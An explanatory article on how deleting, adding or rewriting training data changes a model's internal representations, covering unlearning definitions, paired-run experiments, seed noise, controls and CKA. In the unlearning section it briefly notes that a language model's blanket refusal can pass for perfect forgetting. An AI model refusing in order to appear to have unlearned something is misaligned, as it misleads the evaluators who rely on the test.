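# How deleting or adding training data changes what a model represents internally

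## What it means to retrain on altered data

Retraining on altered data means changing the examples a machine-learning model learns from and training again, instead of editing the finished model. Companies do it to comply with privacy law or correct mistakes, and researchers do it to find out what a particular set of examples contributed. The new model may give different answers from the old one, or reach the same answers differently, because training shapes a model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

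### How examples become an output

*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) uses ViT-Tiny, a small neural network for images, and CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, such as leopards, tigers and buses, that fall into 20 broader groups. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, start with random values. The training program feeds in a batch of labelled photographs, compares the network's scores with the correct labels and summarizes the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. After many such steps, the program can discard the photographs, because whatever the network learned from them is in the weights.

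Most of the weights go into turning an image $x$ into a vector of activations $\phi(x)$, its representation. The last layer, the prediction head, turns that vector into one score per class. Dolgova and colleagues write the whole model as

$$f(x) = W^\top \phi(x),$$

where $W$ is the head's weight matrix. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. Earlier layers have representations of their own, and researchers choose which layer to examine.

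The effect of a single example is also easiest to see in the head. Suppose the program takes one training step on a leopard photograph $x_i$ and updates only the head. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and $\eta$ is the step size, the new head is $W - \eta\,\phi(x_i)g_i^\top$. The scores for any other image $x$ then shift by $-\eta\,(\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x))\,g_i$. The product in brackets is large when the two representations point the same way, so the leopard photograph can change the scores of other leopard images a lot, those of tigers somewhat, and those of buses hardly at all. In ordinary training the earlier weights change too, so the example also affects which images the model represents as similar.

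### Features, and how researchers look for them

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of response across many inputs. A model often encodes a feature as a direction in the space of activations. For example, a classifier might have a feature that is strong for spotted animals and weak for vehicles. If the vector $v$ points along that feature's direction, the projection $v^\top\phi(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is present in image $x$. Many concepts are encoded this way, though the survey also lists counterexamples that no single direction captures.

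Dolgova and colleagues define a feature descriptively. They record how separately trained networks represent a fixed set of images, extract each network's main axes of variation, and group axes from different networks when the images score similarly on them. Each group counts as a feature. Barez and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour tied to its concept. Under the descriptive definition, a network can have a feature that it never uses.

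A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether an animal has spots. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains that information, but the head may not rely on it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no property named in advance. It is a separate network that encodes an activation vector $h$ as a long list $z$ of mostly zero entries and then rebuilds $h$ from that list. Its training minimises

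$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $D$ rebuilds the activations from a learned dictionary of directions and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on active entries. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as $h$ has dimensions, on the hypothesis that models pack in more features than they have dimensions. The method can miss things. Barez and colleagues describe general features that fail to fire because a more specific entry has absorbed them, and badly tuned dictionaries in which 10 to 50% of the entries almost never activate. A feature's absence from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence of its absence from the model.

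Steering tests whether a direction $v$ has a causal effect on the model's output. The experimenter adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs and looks for a change in the output. One such direction makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests, although Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also encode refusal elsewhere. When several components produce a behaviour together, researchers call them a circuit, a part of the network's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them.

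### Deleting, adding, reweighting and rewriting

One formula covers most alterations of a dataset. Training lowers the sum

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $\ell$ measures the error on example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and $w_i$ sets how much that example counts. Normally every $w_i$ is 1. Data deletion sets it to 0, either by leaving the example out or by masking its gradient, so that the model processes the example but learns nothing from it. Data addition brings new terms into the sum or repeats an old one, which amounts to setting its $w_i$ to 2. Reweighting allows any other value; a developer might count a doubtful source at half weight.

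Rewriting changes $x_i$ or $y_i$ instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, gives the example of replacing real names and email addresses in a training set with fake ones. Rewriting an example amounts to deleting it and adding a new one, so if the model changes afterwards, an experimenter cannot immediately tell whether the deletion or the addition caused the change.

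A deletion splits the dataset into a forget set, the examples to be removed, and a retain set, the examples that remain. In their main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues removed one class from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups, a fifth of the training data. For example, the forget set might contain the leopard images while the tiger images stay in the retain set.

The effect of retraining also depends on the weights it starts from. Retraining from scratch starts with random weights, and the new model never trains on the forget set. Retraining from a checkpoint starts with weights saved partway through the original run, which saves the computation up to that point. This fully removes the forget set's influence only if the checkpoint was saved before the model trained on any of it. Continued training starts with the finished model, and practitioners usually call it fine-tuning when the new dataset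 is small and specialised. It can teach the model new things, but leaving out the forget set at this stage doesn't remove what the model already learned from it.

Comparing a model with its retrained version can reveal even a small change to the training data. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained a language model on 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Reddit comments. They retrained it on the same comments plus 25,000 tokens from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics, then searched for the phrases whose probability had risen most between the two models. Starting from the word "Turkey", their second-ranked result was "Turkey searched an American plane", which occurs six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. The phrase did not appear in the top 10,000 results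 of an equivalent search of the new model alone. The same comparison works in reverse, so a company that honours a deletion request and releases the retrained model may expose the data it removed.

### Two meanings of "upstream"

Changing the training set is an "upstream" intervention in one sense of the word, because the data come before the model, whereas editing weights or steering activations acts on a model that already exists. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists data curation and direct control of the model as separate kinds of action. It also gives the main argument for direct control, which is that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may cause other unexpected changes.

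In the other sense, a base model is upstream of the models that people make from it by fine-tuning or other adaptation. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe an organisation that further trains a public language model on its own emails to get an autocomplete tool that can handle its acronyms.

A developer who filters the training data for a base model intervenes upstream in both senses, and the downstream models start from the altered weights. The organisation that filters its emails before fine-tuning also intervenes upstream, but changes only its own downstream model.

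### Why people alter training data

The oldest reason for retraining on altered data comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have their personal data erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that if a developer has processed such data unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The EDPB adds that, when deciding what is proportionate, regulators may consider whether the developer could fix the problem in other ways, such as retraining the model.

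Destroying a model is blunter than retraining it. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the facial-recognition company Clarifai confirmed in April 2026 that it had deleted photos the dating site OkCupid gave it in 2014 without users' knowledge, along with the models trained on them. Deleting the models removes the photos' influence, but also everything else the models had learned, which retraining would keep.

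Copyright creates similar pressure. A US federal judge found that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training its legal research platform on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Thomson Reuters Prevails In Copyright Battle With AI Company* (2025). The Third Circuit appeals court also ruled against Ross and stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. But lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

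Developers also remove mislabelled or harmful examples to improve the model's quality. They sometimes use influence functions, which estimate without retraining how a change in one example's weight $w_i$ would change a chosen quantity. Orgad and colleagues cite robot-learning work by Agia and colleagues, who used such estimates to find detrimental demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

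Developers may also want a model to lack a capability altogether, such as knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons. In these cases, it is hard to decide what belongs in the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a system that should "forget" bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too.

Scientists alter data for a different purpose, to test what the data do. The basic design compares training with an example and training without it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a memorisation score of this form, due to Feldman:

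$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $A(D)$ is the training procedure applied to dataset $D$, and the probabilities are over its random choices. A network trained on a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" can learn the wrong label, while a network that never saw the photograph would not call that cat a chair, so the photograph's score is high. A typical, correctly labelled cat photograph scores near zero because the network can learn to recognise that cat from the other cat photographs in the dataset. The score measures the effect on outputs, but researchers can also compare a model's representations with and without an example in the training data.

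### Why retraining is the standard for unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch after every deletion request would cost too much. Unlearning is a cheaper update of the trained model that aims at the same result. Cao and Yang introduced the idea in 2015 and, as *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) recounts, set the goal of a perfect match with a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues, with dataset $D$, forget set $F$ and retain set $R = D\setminus F$, exact unlearning requires

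$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Train}(R)),$$

where $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on everything and $\mathcal{L}$ denotes a probability distribution over models. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on the same data give slightly different weights.

Exact unlearning must produce the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted data. One way to achieve this is to plan for deletion before training. A method called SISA splits the training data into shards and confines each example's influence to one shard, so that, as *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) explains, a deletion does not require retraining the whole model. Most methods instead use approximate unlearning, which requires only that the two distributions be close. A common definition uses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For any set of possible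 models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set may be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the probability that retraining does, plus $\delta$, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped.

A model retrained without the forget set often does not fail on it, so failure on that set does not show that unlearning worked. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of many circles and few stars. A model retrained without two of the circles and one of the stars still classifies those circles correctly, because the remaining circles are enough to teach the class, but it gets the star wrong. An unlearned model that failed on the circles would therefore not match the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about language models, where a blanket refusal to answer looks like perfect forgetting even though a retrained model might give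 a partly correct answer.

The test can also err in the other direction. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned from unauthorised examples of mathematical reasoning. After an update, it no longer answers the questions in those examples but still solves many other kinds of hard problems. Keeping that skill is acceptable only if a model retrained without the examples would also have it.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, of which the forget set provides only samples. Both groups use a retrained model as the standard, but for Triantafillou and colleagues it must be retrained without any examples of the behaviour, including those outside the forget set.

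Neither definition specifies which aspect of the two models has to match. Yoon and colleagues allow the comparison to use weights or behaviour, and two models can produce the same outputs with different representations. Anyone who retrains a model on altered data therefore has to ask what changed inside it, including which features appeared, faded or moved, and whether the data caused the change or two runs on identical data would have differed as much. They also have to find out whether the change affects behaviour, either immediately or only after further training.

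## How to attribute a representation change to the data

To attribute a difference in representations to particular training examples, an experimenter has to hold the rest of training fixed and find out how much the representations would have differed without the change in data.

### The paired run

The basic experiment compares two models, called arms, that are trained identically except that only one model's training data includes the chosen examples. Testing a deletion takes four steps.

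1. Both arms start from the same random weights or the same checkpoint. A checkpoint must include the optimizer state, which for many training programs means running averages of past gradients that help set the next step.
2. Both arms use the same data order and the same schedule, which sets the step size at each point in training.
3. The experimenter removes or replaces the chosen examples in one arm and leaves every other example in its place.
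4. After the same number of steps, the experimenter runs both models on the same inputs and compares their representations at the same layer.

A single pair of training runs can show how one particular model would have turned out on other data, provided both runs use the same starting weights and data order. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this "single-model" data attribution. A company could use it to find out what a customer's photographs did to its deployed model. Most research instead estimates how a training procedure would behave on average, which takes many pairs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. A scientist would need many pairs to support a general claim, such as that leopard photographs give classifiers a feature for spots.

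### Rewriting a stretch of OLMo 2's training

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) applied this design to OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints, to find out which documents lead a model to learn a fact. They measured the accuracy of the model's answers, but the same procedure works with a representation as the outcome.

They first chose test items, including a set from ParaRel, a collection of facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens", where the model has to rank the right answer above other candidates. They counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model first answered correctly there and stayed correct at every checkpoint up to a later cut-off, which makes a lucky guess less likely to count. They then selected the stretch of training data just before that checkpoint as the text to alter.

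Next they matched a document to a fact if the document mentioned both names, here "Greece" and "Athens". This is a rough test. GPT-5 judged a sample of the matches and found that many did not contain enough information to answer the question. A more aggressive version of the experiment matched any document that mentioned either name.

Finally, they replaced each matching document with an unrelated one from the next stretch of training. They resumed training from the checkpoint before the altered text, using the original optimizer state and schedule, and ran 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model. To promote learning instead of suppressing it, they moved matching documents from the next stretch into the current one.

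Replacing the documents that mentioned both names, 0.5 to 4.7% of all documents, lowered accuracy on the target facts. Accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of a baseline that always guesses the most common answer for the relation, so the model was also learning these facts from something else. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed the learning completely, but required changing 17.3 to 43.7% of documents. Accuracy on control facts (all facts outside the target group) barely changed, which is good evidence that the replacements affected particular facts and did not simply make the model worse. Moving matching documents earlier in training raised accuracy on facts that the model would otherwise have learned later, though not to 100%.

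The method also worked for gender bias. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions, which changed less than 1% of the tokens, and the model relied less on the stereotypes to determine whom a pronoun referred to.

Repeated runs from the same checkpoint on the same ordered data gave different results. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to noise from spreading the computation over many GPUs, and they ran each condition three or five times. The noise was large in their tests with multiple-choice science questions. They selected questions that the original run had answered correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100% by construction. For the larger model on the OpenBookQA question set, three reruns on unaltered data averaged only 78.0%. Replacing the documents that a keyword search ranked as most relevant lowered the average to 65.3%. The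 effect of the replacement should be measured against the reruns, which gives a drop of 12.7 points. Measuring it against the original run would give 34.7 points, but 22 of those appear without any change to the data.

If an experimenter selects items because one noisy run got them right, the next run will get some of them wrong through regression to the mean. In the promotion experiments, the effect ran in the opposite direction. The original run answered all the target questions incorrectly, and reruns on the same data got 12 to 21% of them right. Similarly, a feature chosen because it looks strong in one model may look weaker after retraining, even on the same data.

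### Why identical runs differ

Some of the randomness in training is deliberate. The program draws random starting weights, shuffles the data and may crop or flip images at random. A fixed seed makes these choices repeatable. Hardware noise is harder to control. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and delays in memory access can change the order in which it combines their results, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains. Some settings force a fixed order, but they do not guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU.

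These rounding errors matter as much as a new seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. When only the starting weights varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.7% of test images. When the only randomness came from the low-level GPU library, the standard deviation was 0.22 points and the disagreement was 10.5%. The similarity of the models' internal representations also depended little on the source of randomness. They also changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, and the final models still varied about as much, because training amplifies tiny differences.

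In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied this amplification with all noise removed. They copied a network, disturbed one copy once, and trained both on identical batches. At the very start of training, disturbing a single weight was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions. Earlier and larger disturbances also made their final representations differ more. The same disturbance had a much smaller effect when it was applied only 0.5% of the way into training.

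Among other disturbances, Kwok and colleagues added a scaled-down training step on an extra, randomly drawn batch. Swapping a few examples early in training disturbs a run in much the same way, so it can change the representations substantially, regardless of what the examples contain.

Starting from a later checkpoint reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Summers and Dinneen found nearly the full variability in accuracy even when they kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data. Their noise then continued until the end of training, as hardware noise does, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network only once. Longer pretraining does not always help either, since Kwok and colleagues found that the most heavily pretrained model was the least stable during fine-tuning on some language tasks.

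Even with perfect control of the hardware, the experiment needs a third arm to show that the content of the deleted examples mattered. In a fully deterministic pair of training runs, the deletion caused the whole difference between the arms, but deleting other examples might have caused a difference just as large.

### Random deletion as a control

The third arm deletes as many examples as the targeted arm, but at random. Both arms share the disturbance and the smaller dataset, so a larger or more specific shift in the targeted arm suggests that the particular examples removed caused it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), for example, traced attention heads to training text and found that random deletions had a negligible effect.

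In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used random deletion with a diffusion model. This type of model generates an image by starting from noise and, at each step, predicting the noise in the current image and removing some of it. Their dataset, ArtBench2, contains artworks in two styles, ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints) and post-impressionism. In one experiment, they deleted either every image of one style or the same number of images balanced across both, then retrained the model.

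They then measured each model's noise-prediction error on held-out images, giving every model the same noisy versions of them. For a deleted style $c$, they calculated

$$\Delta_c = \left[L^{D_c}(Q_c) - L^{R}(Q_c)\right] - \left[L^{D_c}(Q_{\neg c}) - L^{R}(Q_{\neg c})\right],$$

where $L$ is the average error, $D_c$ the model without style $c$, $R$ the model after random deletion, and $Q_c$ and $Q_{\neg c}$ the test images of the deleted and the remaining style. The first bracket is the extra error on the deleted style compared with random deletion. Subtracting the second removes any extra error that affects both styles equally. The result was positive both times, 0.00127 for ukiyo-e and 0.00146 for post-impressionism.

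The contrast shows that the composition of the deleted set mattered, but it overstates the damage to the deleted style if the model does better than its control on the other style. Deleting one of two equally common styles keeps every painting in the other, while a balanced random deletion of the same size removes half of each. The model without ukiyo-e therefore trains on twice as many post-impressionist paintings as its control. If this makes it better than the control at predicting noise in those paintings, the second bracket is negative and $\Delta_c$ rises, even if it is no worse at predicting noise in ukiyo-e images.

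In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested their attribution method, which ranks training images by how closely the model's internal responses to them match its responses while generating a given picture. They repeatedly retrained the model from the same starting point with either the top-ranked images or a balanced random set of the same size deleted. Deleting the top-ranked images changed the path of training and shifted the distribution of the final models, while random deletion had smaller and less consistent effects.

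They present this result as plots, without the number of runs, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The control also doesn't rule out that the deletion worked by removing a style. If the top-ranked images came mostly from one style, deleting any other images of that style may have worked as well. A random deletion within the style would test this.

### Comparing groups of runs

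Even with a random-deletion arm, one run per arm cannot separate the effect of the data from chance. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a retrained model as

$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi),$$

where $S$ is the training subset, $\xi$ stands for the randomness of the run, $F(S)$ is the average output over all possible runs on $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Averaging $R$ independent runs leaves $F(S)$ alone and divides the variance of the noise by $R$.

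The number of runs an experiment needs depends on the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of $F(S)$ across subsets. Vary and colleagues retrained models on many random subsets and found median ratios of 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. A single run of the image classifier therefore reflects chance much more than the choice of subset. Averaging four runs per subset brings its noise variance below the variance due to the data, and averaging 35 brings it down to a tenth of that variance. For BERT, two runs are enough to reach a tenth. These ratios apply to outputs and random subsets, so a representation measure or a targeted deletion will have its own ratio.

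Seed noise can be large in big models too, and it varies with the measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or the training recipe had moved it, but the average length of the model's written reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Experimenters therefore have to estimate seed noise separately for each measure they use.

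Comparing the two arms within each seed removes some of this noise, because any effect the seed has on both arms cancels in the difference. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether a 3-billion-parameter language model improves if it is first trained on artificial sequences. Scores on two language benchmarks, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, rose substantially in all three seeds. On a grammar test, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with only one pair could have reported either harm or benefit.

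Changing the training data can change how much results vary between runs, as well as their average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as one draw from a distribution of models that the dataset determines. In a small curve-fitting problem from that paper, deleting one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Comparing averages would have missed most of that example's influence. *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 pretraining runs to the five original models of a language-model family, finds that training is mostly consistent but that some runs are outliers. With only three or five runs per arm, it is better to show every run than to give only the averages.

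In an invented example, an experimenter trains an image classifier with five seeds. Each seed has one original model and three retrained ones: one trained on the same data, one without a random subset of it, and one without the leopard images. Each entry in the table is the distance between the retrained model's representations and the original's on the same images, with 0 meaning no difference.

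| Seed | Same data again | Random deletion | Leopards deleted | Leopards minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Deleting the leopards shifts the representations by 0.30 on average, but training again on the same data shifts them by 0.22, so most of that distance would have appeared without the deletion. The last column, which is the fairest test, has a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.023, which for five pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.10. The interval excludes zero, so the experimenter can conclude that deleting leopards shifts the representations more than deleting random images does. The 0.07 is not the size of the leopards' effect, because distances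 between representations do not simply add up.

With seed 3 alone, the experimenter would have seen a difference of 0.03, which is smaller than the range of values from retraining on the same data. Drawing a new random set for each seed also helps, because one unusual set would otherwise distort all five comparisons.

### When an alteration changes more than the chosen examples

Seeds and controls deal with chance, but altering the data may also change several things at once. The simplest is the length of training. If an experimenter deletes a fifth of a dataset, the new model takes a fifth fewer steps when the number of passes through the data is fixed, or sees each remaining example 25% more often when the number of steps is fixed. Adding data lengthens training or, if its length is fixed, makes the model see older examples less often. A random control of the same size shares these side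 effects, which is another reason to include one.

Replacing the deleted examples keeps the length constant but adds new material. In *Rewriting History*, more than 96% of the replacement documents had the same number of tokens as the originals, so the rest of the text stayed in position. Nadkarni and colleagues found that replacement documents expressing the same kind of relation, but without the target pair of names, had much the same effect as unrelated ones, which suggests that losing the specific pair caused the drop in accuracy. Their more aggressive replacement is harder to interpret because it changed 28 to 53% of the tokens and so also altered the general mix of text.

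Masking gradients avoids the need for replacements, but the masked tokens can still affect training. A language model uses each token both as a target to predict from the text before it and as context for predicting what follows. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated these roles by replacing about 10% of the training tokens with wrong ones, either only as targets or only as context. Plausible wrong tokens did less damage than random ones when used as targets, but more when used as context. Masking the loss on the plausible wrong tokens did not reduce the damage, because the model was still learning to predict the next words from them. Marking the same tokens as unreliable in the input removed about 40% of the damage.

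If a developer masks the loss on the name of a pathogen but not on the sentence around it, the model never learns to produce the name but still reads it, and so may learn to represent it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a tradeoff between masking unwanted tokens and replacing them with a placeholder. Masking keeps the context coherent but may let the model form a representation of the tokens, while a placeholder removes them completely but leaves gaps in the text. Masking every token of a document is much closer to deleting it, as long as no unmasked text shares its context. The batch still has fewer tokens to learn from, so the experimenter should mask an equal number of random documents in the control run.

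A shift may also be temporary. Nadkarni and colleagues altered the training data for 150 to 500 steps early in pretraining and tested the model at the end of that stretch. If later training text mentions Greece and Athens again, the two arms could end up alike. Chen and colleagues found that the attention heads they studied formed earlier or later depending on the data but eventually reached similar strength.

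Seed noise also changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models that differed only in their seed. After an initial phase, the predictions converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, although the smaller models never completed this last phase. Seed variation measured at one checkpoint is therefore a poor baseline for a shift measured at another. An experimenter who wants to know whether a shift lasts has to train every model to the end, including the controls, and measure both the shift and the noise at the same checkpoints.

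## How a shift in representation is measured

Two networks can store the same features in different neurons, so their activations may look unrelated even when both compute the same thing. A measure of representation shift has to detect features that the new model has lost or gained without being affected by which neurons store them.

### Why neurons do not line up

The simplest comparison would subtract each neuron's activation in one model from that of the same-numbered neuron in the other. But nothing in training ties a feature to a particular neuron. Suppose one model computes $W^\top\phi(x)$, and a second has the representation $Q\phi(x)$ and the prediction head $QW$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The second model's output is

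$$(QW)^\top Q\phi(x) = W^\top Q^\top Q\,\phi(x) = W^\top\phi(x),$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. Every activation may differ, yet every output is the same. Renumbering the neurons cancels out in the same way.

Rotating or stretching a layer's representation space leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer undoes it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, nevertheless argue that a measure should ignore only rotations and changes of overall scale. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, stretching and rotating can generally turn its representations into those of any other such layer, so a measure that ignored both would give every pair of such layers the same score. Stretching also affects learning, because gradient descent progresses fastest along the directions in which activations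 vary most. Rotation doesn't affect training from the usual random starting weights.

### The Gram matrix and CKA

Rotating a representation leaves the lengths of its vectors and the angles between them unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues therefore compare inputs with each other inside each model first, and compare the models afterwards. The similarities within one model form its Gram matrix, which has a row and a column for every input:

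$$K_{ij} = \phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j).$$

Before calculating it, researchers usually centre the activations by subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) then compares the Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ of two models:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This measure is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the representations match up to rotation and scale.

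Take three inputs and two invented models with two neurons each, already centred:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Tiger | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Bus | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |

Across the three inputs, neuron 1 has the values 1, 1, −2 in model A and −1, 1, 0 in model B. The correlation between them is zero, and so is the correlation for neuron 2. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would suggest that the models have nothing in common. But model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, and both have the Gram matrix

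$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix},$$

so their CKA is 1.

Now suppose that retraining model A without leopards gives a model C that represents leopards exactly like tigers, with both at (1, 0) and the bus at (−2, 0). Its Gram matrix is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2\\ 1 & 1 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The products of matching entries in $K$ and $L$ sum to 36, the squared entries of $K$ sum to 40, and the squared entries of $L$ sum to 36. The CKA between models A and C is therefore $36/(\sqrt{40}\sqrt{36})$, or about 0.95. Model C no longer distinguishes leopards from tigers, but the score has dropped only about 0.05 from 1.

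The score stays high because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which a representation varies most. Model A has an axis that separates animals from buses, with strength 6 (the sum of squared activations along it), and one that separates leopards from tigers, with strength 2. CKA squares these strengths, giving 36 and 4, so losing the second axis lowers the score only slightly. Doubling the activations of model A's first neuron would raise its CKA with model C to 0.997.

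CKA is nonetheless good at recognising corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and looked for each layer's closest counterpart in the other networks. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several versions of an older method, canonical correlation analysis. They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with others trained on CIFAR-100. Only the early layers were similar, so an experimenter who examines just those layers may miss the effect of a change in data.

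### Where CKA misleads

CKA depends on the number of inputs as well as on the models. With few inputs and many neurons, it tends towards its maximum, according to work cited in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026). *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of spurious similarity for the same reason. In *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that no formula for estimating CKA from a sample gives the true value on average over many samples. They propose a related distance that can be estimated without this bias.

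The similarity score can also change when the information in the models has not. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that rescaling or duplicating features changes their weight in centered kernel alignment (CKA), even if the two models encode the same things. A higher similarity score also doesn't reliably mean that the models' outputs agree more. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that their representations were more similar for images on which their predictions disagreed than for images on which they agreed.

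Dolgova and colleagues used CKA to compare a reference model, retrained without the forget set, with other retrained models and with unlearned ones. For ViT-Tiny, the other retrained models were much closer to the reference than any unlearned model was. For ResNet-56, an image network of a different design, the retrained models differed so much from one another that an unlearning method called AMUN scored as high as an independent retraining run, or slightly higher. Someone who looked only at AMUN's score might conclude that it had reproduced retraining.

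The difference between the architectures may come partly from their starting weights. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Dolgova and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Tiny from weights pretrained on a large image collection, but trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 alone. Whatever the cause, a single retrained ResNet-56 is a poor reference, so CKA, like any other measure of shift, needs a baseline of repeated runs.

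### Scoring missing and extra features separately

Dolgova and colleagues' own measure, the directional feature discrepancy, compares groups of models, normally 20 per group. It builds on *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), by Jiang, Baek and Kolter, which introduced the idea of clustering the features of separately trained models. One group, such as the models retrained without the forget set, serves as the reference. The calculation has four steps.

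1. Extract each model's principal components, its main axes of variation, on a shared set of inputs. Each component has a response pattern $u$, with one score per input, and a strength $\lambda$. Keep the strongest $K$ components, enough to cover at least 80% of the total strength. For ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, this took 75 components, and for ResNet-56 it took 30.
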